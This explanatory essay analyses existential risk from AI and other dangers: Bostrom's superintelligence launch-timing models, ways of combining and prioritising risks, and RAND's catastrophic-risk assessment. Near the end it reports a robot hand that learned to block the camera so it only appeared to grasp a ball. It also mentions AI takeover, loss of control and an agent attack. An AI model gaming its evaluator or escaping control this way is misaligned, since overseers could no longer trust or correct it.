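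They also explain that the danger might fall because, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. A society accepts risky technologies for the sake of growth while it is poor, then spends heavily on protection or bans the worst of them once it is rich. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In an illustrative simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

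The argument needs several assumptions. One is that all technologies speed up together. A world that got better at making pathogens but not vaccines would become more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so speeding up everything else makes an avoidable catastrophe certain.

The danger also has to come from possessing technologies rather than from introducing them. If each new invention carries its own risk when it is introduced, going faster may only bring those risks closer together. Doubling the speed of progress would halve the length of the dangerous period. If it also doubled the danger each year, the total risk would stay the same. If it made each year four times as dangerous, the total risk would double.

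Finally, governments have to respond sensibly. The simulation assumes that they always strike the best balance between consumption and safety, as judged by someone who cares somewhat less about the future than the present. People's desire for more consumption also has to weaken quickly enough as they get richer, or even the best policy would not prevent an eventual catastrophe. The authors acknowledge that real policy may be much worse, and it seems to be, since governments mostly ignored the advice of the 11 panels on pandemics.

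A race to build superintelligence fits these assumptions poorly. It speeds up AI more than it speeds up AI safety research, and superintelligence is the standard example of a transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, and that their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. Their argument supports AI that speeds up every field, including safety research and public health, more than it supports reaching superintelligence as soon as possible.

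### Counting ordinary deaths

Bostrom makes waiting look far worse by counting everyone who would die in the meantime, mostly of disease and old age. He first compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that if superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and so live another 1,400 years on average.

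Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

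The 97% figure applies only if nobody can wait for AI to become safer. Bostrom then calculates how long to wait when waiting is possible. These are some results from the simplest version of his model.

| Failure risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
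| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The case for a long delay is strongest when AI safety progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, launching early is often better, because people would die during the wait for little gain in safety. If progress is very fast, the wait is short because the safety work is soon finished.

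Bostrom then adds other considerations, such as a preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after the launch, and a dislike of gambling with one's life. For a system whose failure risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay then ranges from zero to almost four years.

He also expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it and use it in their work. In one version, the failure risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year. This favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely. But he thinks the world may also be unusually dangerous by then, because AI just short of that level could spread biological weapons or help start a war, which is a reason to keep the pause short.

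Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose the launch date, and trying to change it would have other effects. The best date also varies by person, because old or seriously ill people have less to lose from an early launch than young, healthy people.

### How 1% becomes 97%

Binder's example says to wait until the failure risk is about 1%, while Bostrom's first calculation accepts 97%. They can differ this much without disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best moment to launch is when the failure risk falls to

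(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. This is almost the same as Binder's formula, except that the chance of an ordinary person dying has replaced the chance of human extinction. Bostrom's *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which is 25 times Binder's 0.1%.

| What people want to protect | Acceptable risk if AI gets 10% safer each year | Acceptable risk if the choice is now or never |
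|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival, with a background risk of 0.1% a year | 1% | 9.5%, for survival over the next century |
| The lifespans of people now alive | 19% | 97% |

Replacing extinction with ordinary death raises the acceptable risk about nineteenfold if people can wait, and about tenfold if they can't. The rest of the gap, from 19% to 97%, comes from taking away the option to wait. (The 9.5% also depends on the period. Over a thousand years it would be 63%, if nobody found another way to reduce the danger.)

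Bostrom's waiting times may be too short even for someone who shares his aim. His model uses a constant death rate of 2.5%, which would mean more than 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people die near the end of that time, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With a death rate of 0.75%, the 19% threshold falls to about 6%. For a system that starts at a 20% risk and gets 10% safer each year, the best wait goes from eight months to about 11 years. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, which would shorten the wait a little, but the best wait would still be closer to a decade than to a few months.

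### Future generations and consent

Critics objected most strongly to the aim itself. Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and in *Full speed ahead!* the mathematician Haggstrom is surprised that Bostrom left them out. He suspects that Bostrom will defend the paper as a mere calculation while others use it to justify a race. He thinks a researcher is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leaving the one that counts future people for later.

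Bostrom replied to similar complaints on the forum that he would not endorse this stance as the whole truth about ethics, but that it may be part of the truth and so is worth working out separately. He also argued that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. These are fair reasons for doing the calculation. But he also cites his 2003 paper, which found that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who counts future people, if the delays reduce existential risk. Anyone who gives both views some weight can't choose a launch date using only one of them.

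A small concern for future people is enough to lengthen the best wait. A commenter on the forum reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to help later generations exist. In one case, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect 1,008 more years on average, instead of 1,120, and the risk of failure at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

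The same commenter pointed out that Bostrom's first calculation treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet it is the better of the two for anyone who cares about future generations, because about 250 million people would survive and could have descendants. Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable, only shown that life expectancy would rise at any risk below it. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance. That may be so, but the life-expectancy calculation leaves out that moral difference.

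Haggstrom also complains that the paper doesn't address consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too much, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. He doubts they would, guessing that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

When a forum critic complained that the surgery analogy ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision and that his analysis could inform it. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is not fully legitimate, and is interested in how people might influence it. This explains why he wrote the paper, but not who has the right to decide. Heart surgery risks only the patient's life, while superintelligence would risk the lives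 of 8.3 billion people whose interests differ. On Bostrom's own account, the best date to launch it for an 85-year-old may be too early for her grandchildren.

The critics also object that the model, like Binder's, allows only for success or the death of everyone. A superintelligence might instead obey a small group that used it to dominate everyone else forever. One commenter thinks such outcomes are typical when alignment narrowly fails, and that this one is becoming more probable. Adding this possibility to the models would make an early launch less attractive, especially if life under that regime were worse than death.

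### Medicine without superintelligence

Much of the benefit in Bostrom's calculation comes from curing ageing, which people might do without superintelligence. He writes that if everyone expected a treatment within five years that slowed age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to delay the launch by 50 years, because most people could expect to live to see it.

A forum critic accepted this but complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the progress of AI safety in great detail. Bostrom answered that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but that progress so far has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. He was less hopeful about freezing people after death to revive them later, because hardly anyone signs up, though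 he said the technology may already work.

The missing probability matters because Bostrom's results depend heavily on the death rate. He did test the effect of a sudden fall in deaths to the level he expects after a successful launch. For a system that already exists and has a 50% chance of failure, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 if people care more about the distant future. Bostrom may be right that a breakthrough on this scale is unlikely soon, but smaller advances would also reduce the number of deaths during a pause. If medicine halved the yearly death rate he assumes, the 19% threshold would fall to about 10%.

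Superintelligence might also improve medicine less than he hopes, or help fewer people. Another commenter noted that if only 3,000 billionaires received the treatment, average life expectancy would hardly change. If everyone received it but gained only 20 years, and AI got 10% safer with each year of waiting, people should launch once the risk fell to about 6%, not 19%.

### Staking everything on one bet

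The blogger Scott Alexander agrees with Aaronson that fear of new technology has often done more harm than the technology would have. But he thinks AI is different, and explains why with the example of a gambler who has $1,000 and can guess a coin flip correctly 75% of the time. Each dollar she bets returns $1.50 on average. If she bet everything on each of five flips, she would end up with about $7,600 on average, but only because she would have so much if she won all five. She would have a 76% chance of losing everything. According to a rule called the Kelly criterion, she should bet half her money each time, which makes it grow fastest in the long run.

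Most technologies are likely to do more good than harm, and the harm they can do is limited. Leaded petrol and thalidomide did terrible damage, but society mostly recovered and kept the benefits of its other inventions. A technology that could kill everyone puts all those benefits at risk. If people tried ten such technologies, each with an even chance of going well, they would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. Alexander does not want humanity to give up on AI for ever, because he finds it depressing to imagine a future in which people never try to build it and die out from something else a century or two later.

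His argument is a strong reply to the 97% figure. At that level of risk, launching gives people an average of 42 more years instead of 40, but only because a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years outweighs a 97% chance of dying at once. Launching on those odds repeats the gambler's mistake on a much larger scale. That mistake cannot arise in Binder's model, which maximizes only the chance of survival, so no length of life can compensate for a higher chance of extinction.

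The comparison is flawed, though, because a gambler who stays out of the casino keeps her $1,000, while people who decline to build superintelligence still face nuclear war and engineered pathogens. If those dangers carried a 1% risk of extinction each year, never building it would still end in extinction, only later. At 0.1% a year, waiting two decades adds about 2 percentage points of risk. The wait is worth that added risk if AI's risk of failure is still 10% or more and is falling by even a few percent a year.

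## Adding the risks together and deciding where effort helps most

Simply adding up the percentages for different dangers overstates the total, because humanity can go extinct only once. To get through the century, people have to survive every danger they face. If the dangers are independent, so that one is no likelier in futures where another strikes, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the separate chances, and

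total risk = 1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ)

Ord's estimates imply roughly a 10% existential risk from AI and 7.4% from everything else. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.926, or 83.3%, so the total risk is 16.7%, or Ord's one in six.

If AI became perfectly safe, the total risk would fall by 9.3 percentage points, to 7.4%. If everything else became safe instead, it would fall by 6.7 points, to 10%. These two reductions add up to about 0.7 points less than the total risk because there is a 0.7% chance (10% × 7.4%) that both dangers would have been fatal, in which case removing only one would not help. The epidemic study had the opposite problem, with shares that added up to 189%.

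### Dangers with a common cause

Few of these dangers are independent. Hostility between great powers, for example, could make governments careless with AI and also readier to use nuclear or biological weapons. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises researchers for treating these risks as nearly separate, an assumption that lets people ask which one is biggest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coming century is equally likely to be hostile or cooperative. In a hostile century, AI carries an 18% risk and everything else 13.8%. In a cooperative one, the figures are 2% and 1%. The averages are still 10% and 7.4%, and the total falls only slightly, to 16.1%, because the two risks now tend to be high in the same futures. But the best target is now great-power hostility, which would not appear on a list of dangers ranked by size. Making AI perfectly safe would cut the total by 8.7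 percentage points, while guaranteeing a cooperative century would cut it by 13.

Yang and Sandberg (2022) favour this kind of broad work in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that helping groups think and decide better would make society more resilient against many dangers at once. But a shared cause may be very hard to remove, and the 13 points are of no use to a donor who has no idea how to end the hostility.

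The formula for independent dangers also leaves out disasters that cause extinction only in combination. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) puts these in a separate category to avoid counting them twice. Preventing a war that would have made a later pandemic deadlier therefore prevents more harm than the list counts under war alone.

### What the next dollar buys

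The best strategy in the same economic analysis is to concentrate on the dominant danger. In its example, one danger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction each year and the next largest has a 1 in 10 billion chance. Cutting the first by a tenth then does far more good than halving all the others. That holds when one danger is 100,000 times as large as the next, but estimates for AI and other dangers are much closer together. With Ord's figures, cutting the AI risk by a tenth removes 1 percentage point, while halving the rest removes 3.7. Even with the superforecasters' median estimates for extinction, 0.38% for AI and about 0.09% for the other dangers, halving the rest does slightly more good.

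Removing a percentage point of risk also lowers the total by almost as much whichever risk it comes from. Taking one point off the AI risk lowers the total by 0.93 points, and taking one point off all the other risks combined lowers it by 0.90. Where to spend money therefore depends on how many points it would remove, and little on how large each risk is.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) work out the general rule in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. Let *s* be the chance of surviving a danger, and *a* the amount by which that chance would rise if the whole budget were spent on that danger. Money should go first to the danger with the lowest *s*/*a*. The rule gives surprising answers when survival is unlikely. If people have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because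 the chance of surviving both would be 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

The researchers then asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three dangers. On average, they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that people were least likely to survive. Underfunding those dangers would matter much less in practice, since the experiment used survival chances as low as 1%. Elga agreed in an online exchange that the starting level makes only a modest difference when every risk is below 10%. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 90% and 99%, cutting the larger risk by one percentage point is worth only 10% more than cutting the smaller one by the same amount. Spreading the money evenly may also be less of a mistake than it seems, because the experiment assumed that the last dollar spent on a danger does as much good as the first. Elga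 and colleagues admit that this is usually unrealistic, and spreading money around makes more sense when returns diminish.

Many donors use a rougher method that considers a problem's importance, its tractability (how much extra effort would help) and its neglectedness (how little others are doing about it). A dollar usually achieves more on a neglected problem, because nobody has yet taken the cheapest and most useful steps. The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives an example of neglect in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty and 40 million Americans in relative poverty, yet far more money goes to helping the Americans.

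A smaller danger can therefore deserve the next dollar. Suppose that another $100 million would cut the AI risk by a hundredth of its size. Suppose it would cut the other risks by three hundredths, because some cheap measures against them still lack funding. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Where the $100 million goes | Change in that risk | Total risk afterwards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 16.66% | – |
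| AI safety | 10% to 9.9% | 16.57% | 0.09 points |
| Other dangers | 7.4% to 7.18% | 16.46% | 0.20 points |

The money does twice as much good against the smaller risk. If donors kept sending it there, they would run out of cheap measures, and AI safety would eventually become the better choice.

Ord suggests that when people don't know which danger is more tractable, the world should divide its money in proportion to each danger's share of the total risk. On his figures, AI would get about 57%. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he gives no proof, and that the source he credits offers the rule only as a conjecture. But the rule does follow if raising the spending on any danger by 1% always removes the same small fraction of its remaining risk. An extra dollar then removes an amount of risk proportional to *r*/*x*, where *r* is the remaining risk and *x* is current spending. Moving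 money between dangers stops helping once *r*/*x* is equal for all of them, which is Ord's rule. A single donor can't set the world's budget, so a donor should give to whichever danger gets less than its share, which depends on what others already spend.

The critique also faults Ord for hardly trying to estimate tractability. It suggests that AI may be the harder problem, because researchers don't know exactly how a disaster would unfold, whereas biologists understand pandemics well and the remaining work is mostly engineering and policy. The evidence on safeguards against epidemics gives this some support. But not knowing how an AI disaster would unfold is weak evidence that money spent on preventing one would be wasted. If a research programme is equally likely to prove ten times as useful as estimated or a tenth as useful, its average value is about five times the estimate.

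The critique also objects that Ord offers too many ways to set priorities. One person might put AI first because it is the largest danger and may give no warning, and another might choose nuclear war because it could come sooner and would leave the survivors more vulnerable. They could settle much of this by both estimating how far a given amount of money would lower the total risk, though they would still disagree about the numbers. A danger that comes without warning leaves less time to respond, and a war that weakens the survivors increases the other risks, so both considerations would already affect the estimate.

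### Why a higher risk need not make safety more valuable

Many writers on existential risk say that reducing it does an astronomical amount of good, because so many people could live in later centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model that Ord devised to argue that this case often does not get stronger as the risk gets higher, though it seems natural that it should.

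In the model, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

A risk of 20% a century makes the future worth four centuries of human life, and a risk of 0.1% makes it worth 999.

Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* but has no effect on later ones. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

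*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk level cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk both gain half a century's worth of value. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also means humanity has a shorter future to protect. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only *v*. If cuts are measured in percentage points, a higher risk makes each cut less valuable, since one point off a 20% risk gains 0.05*v* and one point off a 2% risk gains 0.5*v*.

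Later centuries may be worth more than this one if more people live in them or people live better lives. Thorstad models this by letting the value of a century grow in proportion to its distance from the present. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 20% a century, and 50*v* if it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the distance, the cut is worth 4.5*v* and almost 50,000*v*. Growth makes safety work more valuable in every case, but far more so when the risk is low.

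In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies the argument to a proposed $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Under the most favourable of the original estimates, the programme would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes a total extinction risk of 20% a century and that the programme helps only in this century, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for good global health charities. A high risk from AI and other dangers can thus make work on pandemics look like a worse investment, even if the pandemic risk stays the same.

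### AI as a single danger

A constant risk describes nuclear arsenals better than it describes the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose instead that AI brings a single danger *a* this century, and that everything else brings a lasting baseline risk *b* in every century, including this one. The future is worth (1 − *a*) × *v*(1 − *b*)/*b*, and removing the danger from AI gains

*a* × *v*(1 − *b*)/*b*

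The table applies this to a 10% danger from AI and compares it with two ways of reducing the other dangers.

| Achievement | Gain if *b* is 7.4% a century | Gain if *b* is 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 10% danger from AI | 1.25*v* | 100*v* |
| Remove all other danger for this century only | 0.9*v* | 0.9*v* |
| Halve the other danger in every century | 12*v* | 900*v* |

If the baseline risk is 7.4% per century, humanity can expect only about 12.5 more centuries even if AI is perfectly safe, and a 10% danger from AI puts a tenth of that at stake. If the baseline is 0.1%, the same danger puts a tenth of 999 centuries at stake. A high baseline that lasts therefore makes the long-run case for AI safety about 80 times weaker. By contrast, a one-time 10% danger from AI lowers the long-run value of work on other dangers by only a tenth.

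Reducing existential risk would also protect people alive today, whatever happens in later centuries. If each catastrophe killed everyone, removing the danger from AI would save, on average, about 770 million of today's 8.3 billion people. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth paying for on these grounds alone.

The largest gains are in the bottom row of the table, but they require a permanent change. Thorstad doubts that anyone can bring this about, and asks whether institutions founded today will still have descendants in millions of years. People who think the long-run value of AI safety is enormous usually expect a low baseline for a different reason. They believe the danger will fall by itself or because of AI.

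### Whether the dangerous period will end

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations become able to destroy themselves before they become wise enough not to, and that those which survive this "time of perils" are then fairly safe. Thorstad agrees that a time of perils would restore the astronomical value of reducing risk, but only if it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the period and someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% a century, the gain is 16*v*. The gain is only 0.4*v* if the period lasts 20 centuries, and 1.6*v* if it lasts two but the risk only falls to 1%. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do a great deal to reduce the danger if it lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, she will almost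 certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

Defenders of the "time of perils" view expect the dangerous period to be short. One of them, commenting on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, thinks the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The commenter expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop biological attacks, and local production to help industry recover from a collapse. They also expect aligned AI to block misaligned AI, and think it could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

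Another commenter argues that a constant risk is the wrong assumption for anyone who is unsure what the risk is. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to be 7.4% or 0.1% a century. After 20 centuries, humanity would have a 21% chance of still existing in the first case and a 98% chance in the second. Survivors could then be 82% confident that they lived in the safer world, and the expected risk would have fallen from 3.75% to 1.4% without any change in the world itself. Putting the average risk of 3.75% into the formula gives a gain of 2.6*v* from removing the 10% danger from AI. The correct method is to work out the gain in each world and then take the average, which gives 51*v*.

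Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall and finds each too weak. The first is that people will become wiser. He argues that the government of a united world would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as the government of a country with 5% of the world's population, which is too small a change to produce the fall in risk that defenders need. This argument seems too pessimistic, since a united world would also have much less use for nuclear arsenals.

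The second reason is the economists' argument that richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that an early version treats consumption as the source of danger, when the worst dangers come from technology. He also objects that safety research can itself be dangerous. A method for steering asteroids away from Earth, for example, could also steer them towards it. The newer version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner connects the danger to technology directly, which answers the first objection but not the second. The third reason is that people will settle other planets. That would protect them against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural dangers at only 1 in 10,000 a century, and a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars too.

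In raising these doubts, Thorstad deliberately sets aside the defenders' strongest argument, which is that AI may end the dangerous period. *Charting the precipice*, a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that the full argument may need. Aligned AI would have to be able to deal with the other dangers, stay aligned indefinitely and never fall under the control of people who would misuse it. Preventing engineered pandemics might require more surveillance than voters would accept. AI might also speed up the invention of new weapons, or start arms races that make war harder to prevent.

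If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the argument would have a 0.56% chance of holding. Rethink Priorities rightly warns against taking this calculation seriously. The premises are probably not independent, since an AI able to prevent pandemics would probably also be good at stopping a misaligned rival. The result also depends heavily on the chance assigned to each premise, and at 95% it rises to 40%.

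Even a modest chance of a much lower baseline is enough to matter. If the baseline has a 10% chance of being 0.1% a century and otherwise stays at 7.4%, removing the danger from AI gains about 11*v* on average. With only a 1% chance, the gain is 2.2*v*. A 1% chance that the baseline falls to one in a million would be worth far more, 1,000*v*. But the decision would then depend almost entirely on a possibility that is 99% likely to be false, and Rethink Priorities notes that many people regard choosing this way as fanatical.

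If AI would end the dangerous period, making it safe is far better than never building it. Suppose the baseline stays at 7.4% a century without AI, but falls to 0.1% after this century if people build an aligned superintelligence. Never building it leaves a future worth 12.5*v*. Building it with a 10% chance of disaster leaves one worth about 830*v*, and building it safely, about 930*v*. On these assumptions, removing the 10% risk gains around 100 centuries of human life, while giving up AI for ever loses about 800. People can still wait while AI becomes safer, and can use the models of delay to estimate how long, so this is no argument for building it quickly. If AI would leave the baseline at 7.4%, though, never building it is better than building it with a 10% risk, by 1.25*v*.

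## Whether AI belongs on one list with nuclear war and pandemics

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022 required the US Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the dangers that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. The assessment they commissioned lists AI with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Some people think AI is too different from the other risks to be on the list, and others think the case for including it has not been made.

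### A list made by law

The Act's examples in the U.S. Code are nuclear war, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, collisions with asteroids or comets, and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". The list does not include AI by name. The assessment by Willis and colleagues at RAND covers AI under emerging technologies and synthetic biology under pandemics. So AI has a separate entry because the people who carried out the Act gave it one, and they could have given one to biotechnology instead.

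Congress wanted the first report within a year and a new one every ten years. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) reports that the department published the assessment around the end of October 2024, about ten months late.

RAND's researchers asked how each danger might come about, what harm it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. They divided the harm into deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed relatively few people but wrecked governments everywhere could therefore count as a catastrophe, though it would fall far short of the 10% threshold.

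| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One eruption in about 15,000 years | Clear but incomplete geological record | Constant |
| Asteroid or comet | One impact with global effects in about 10 million years | Geological record and observation of the sky | Constant or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
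| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones | Rising |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little evidence and little rigorous modelling | Rising, by an unknown amount |

### Comparing dangers without probabilities

The Act called for an assessment of risk over the next 30 years. On RAND's figures, the chance of a supereruption in that time is about 0.2%, and the chance of an asteroid impact with global effects is about 0.0003%. The other rows have no comparable numbers. Willis and colleagues did not try to produce a full set because the evidence for several of the dangers is too sparse. AI is new, and the processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. They thought asking experts to guess would not help much, because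 nobody should have much confidence in the answers.

The researchers also doubted that probability estimates for different disasters would be comparable. Estimates for asteroids come from orbits and craters, while those for nuclear war come from judgements about what a few leaders might do. They thought that ranking the two by probability would obscure more than it clarified. They preferred to describe step by step how each disaster could unfold, so that a government could see where to interrupt it and could test its plans against many scenarios.

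This works well for emergency planning but doesn't settle how to divide a budget. An official who must choose between vaccine factories and AI safety research still has to judge which would prevent more harm, and that judgement involves a probability even if no one writes it down. Congress also asked for an estimate of the total risk over 30 years. The Act excuses estimates for individual threats when they would not be feasible or credible, but it makes no such exception for the total. RAND's summary gives no total, only the finding that the overall risk has been rising and will probably continue to rise. Even a very wide range would have been more informative, and the team did publish one for nuclear war.

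### What RAND found for AI

Willis and colleagues see AI chiefly as an amplifier, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. They think a machine is unlikely to launch nuclear weapons by itself. They find it more plausible that a faulty AI system would report a false attack to a commander, who would then order retaliation. In biology, they stress that designing a dangerous molecule on a computer is a long way from making it in a laboratory. They found too little evidence to suggest that such effects would cause a global catastrophe within 30 years.

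They were more dismissive of an AI takeover. They called its likelihood over a century unknowable, found no compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years, and described the scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". Yet they also cited surveys from 2016 and 2022 in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The figure in a similar 2019 survey was 2%.

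The dismissal is hard to reconcile with a warning in the same assessment that "Low confidence is not a proxy for low probability." Evidence too thin to show that AI could take over may also be too thin to rule that out. Since 2024, people who study loss of control have also gained real cases to examine, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

RAND's table of remedies groups the responses to each danger by whether they make the event less likely, interrupt it, limit the damage or help recovery. Developers could make an AI catastrophe less likely by building safer systems or pausing until they have safety protocols. People could interrupt one by keeping control of high-risk decisions, monitoring AI systems after release and withdrawing those that go wrong. The table has nothing for limiting the damage from AI, and marks recovery as "not applicable" because the possible disasters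 are too uncertain. No other danger has that label. Even for supervolcanoes, which nobody has a credible way to prevent, the table lists warnings and large-scale evacuations.

The label "AI risk" is hard to reconcile with the finding that AI mostly amplifies other dangers. If AI helps someone start a pandemic, hospitals and vaccine makers can respond as they would to any other pandemic.

The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, also requires the department to add a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe to each of the federal government's joint emergency plans. Within a year of that addition, the emergency agency must test the strategy in a national exercise, and a report to Congress must follow. An earlier version of the bill, described in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, would have given much of this work to a committee, which would also have judged whether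 the government could keep functioning through each kind of disaster. It is unclear whether the department has written the strategy or the agency has held the exercise. RAND has since studied public opinion about the same six dangers in *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*.

The next full assessment is due by December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, but the AI chapter was out of date within two years.

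### Is AI too different from the rest?

A list doesn't have to give its entries equal weight, and RAND's includes an asteroid impact that happens once in 10 million years. Still, some people who fear AI most would object that a list makes it look too small. Ord put the existential risk from AI at about 10% and the risk from everything else at about 7%, which one row in six hardly conveys. People may also treat the entries too equally. The Americans in Elga's experiment spread imaginary money too evenly over three dangers, and officials might do the same with six. Rough estimates of size would help to prevent this, which is another reason to regret that they are missing. The order of the dangers can also depend on the outcome considered, as it did in the superforecasters' answers about extinction and global catastrophe.

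A second difficulty is that AI changes the other risks on the list. RAND's researchers partly solved this in a chart comparing the evidence for each risk, by plotting "AI's effects on existing risks" separately from "unaligned artificial general intelligence". A list could do the same, with AI as one of the causes in the rows for war and pandemics, and a separate row for systems that escape control. This would also make it easier to avoid counting the same catastrophe twice. Many of the risks already affect one another. Willis and colleagues note that a severe pandemic could raise the risk of war, that warming can spread disease to new regions, and that a very large asteroid impact could set off a supervolcano. AI has little effect on the natural risks. It may help astronomers find asteroids, but there is no obvious way it could cause an impact.

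Separating the two kinds of AI danger would also reduce confusion. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) that confusion over how to define and distinguish severe AI hazards could make it harder for policymakers to see what is unique about them. A single row labelled "AI" makes this confusion more likely because it covers both a terrorist using a chatbot and a system that nobody can switch off.

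AI systems can also adapt to whatever people do to stop them, whereas an asteroid stays on its course while engineers work out how to deflect it. In a 2017 experiment that Willis and colleagues describe, Christiano and others trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, with a person judging its success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. A much more capable system might find the gaps in a whole set of defences.

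But several of the older dangers adapt too. Governments design missiles to get past missile defences, terrorists look for unguarded targets, and viruses evolve resistance to drugs. This objection therefore separates AI from asteroids and volcanoes more clearly than from war. Only uncontrolled AI would involve an opponent far more intelligent than the defenders, so a government could not estimate the danger from how well its defences had worked against people. That makes the row for uncontrolled AI harder to fill in, but it is not a reason to delete the row.

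Others object that AI is unlike a natural hazard because companies are building it on purpose. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science*, describes companies turning toward general-purpose systems that can act and pursue goals by themselves, and warns of an irreversible loss of control. If a handful of companies are creating the danger, governments could order them to stop, but listing AI with earthquakes and eruptions may make the danger seem inevitable.

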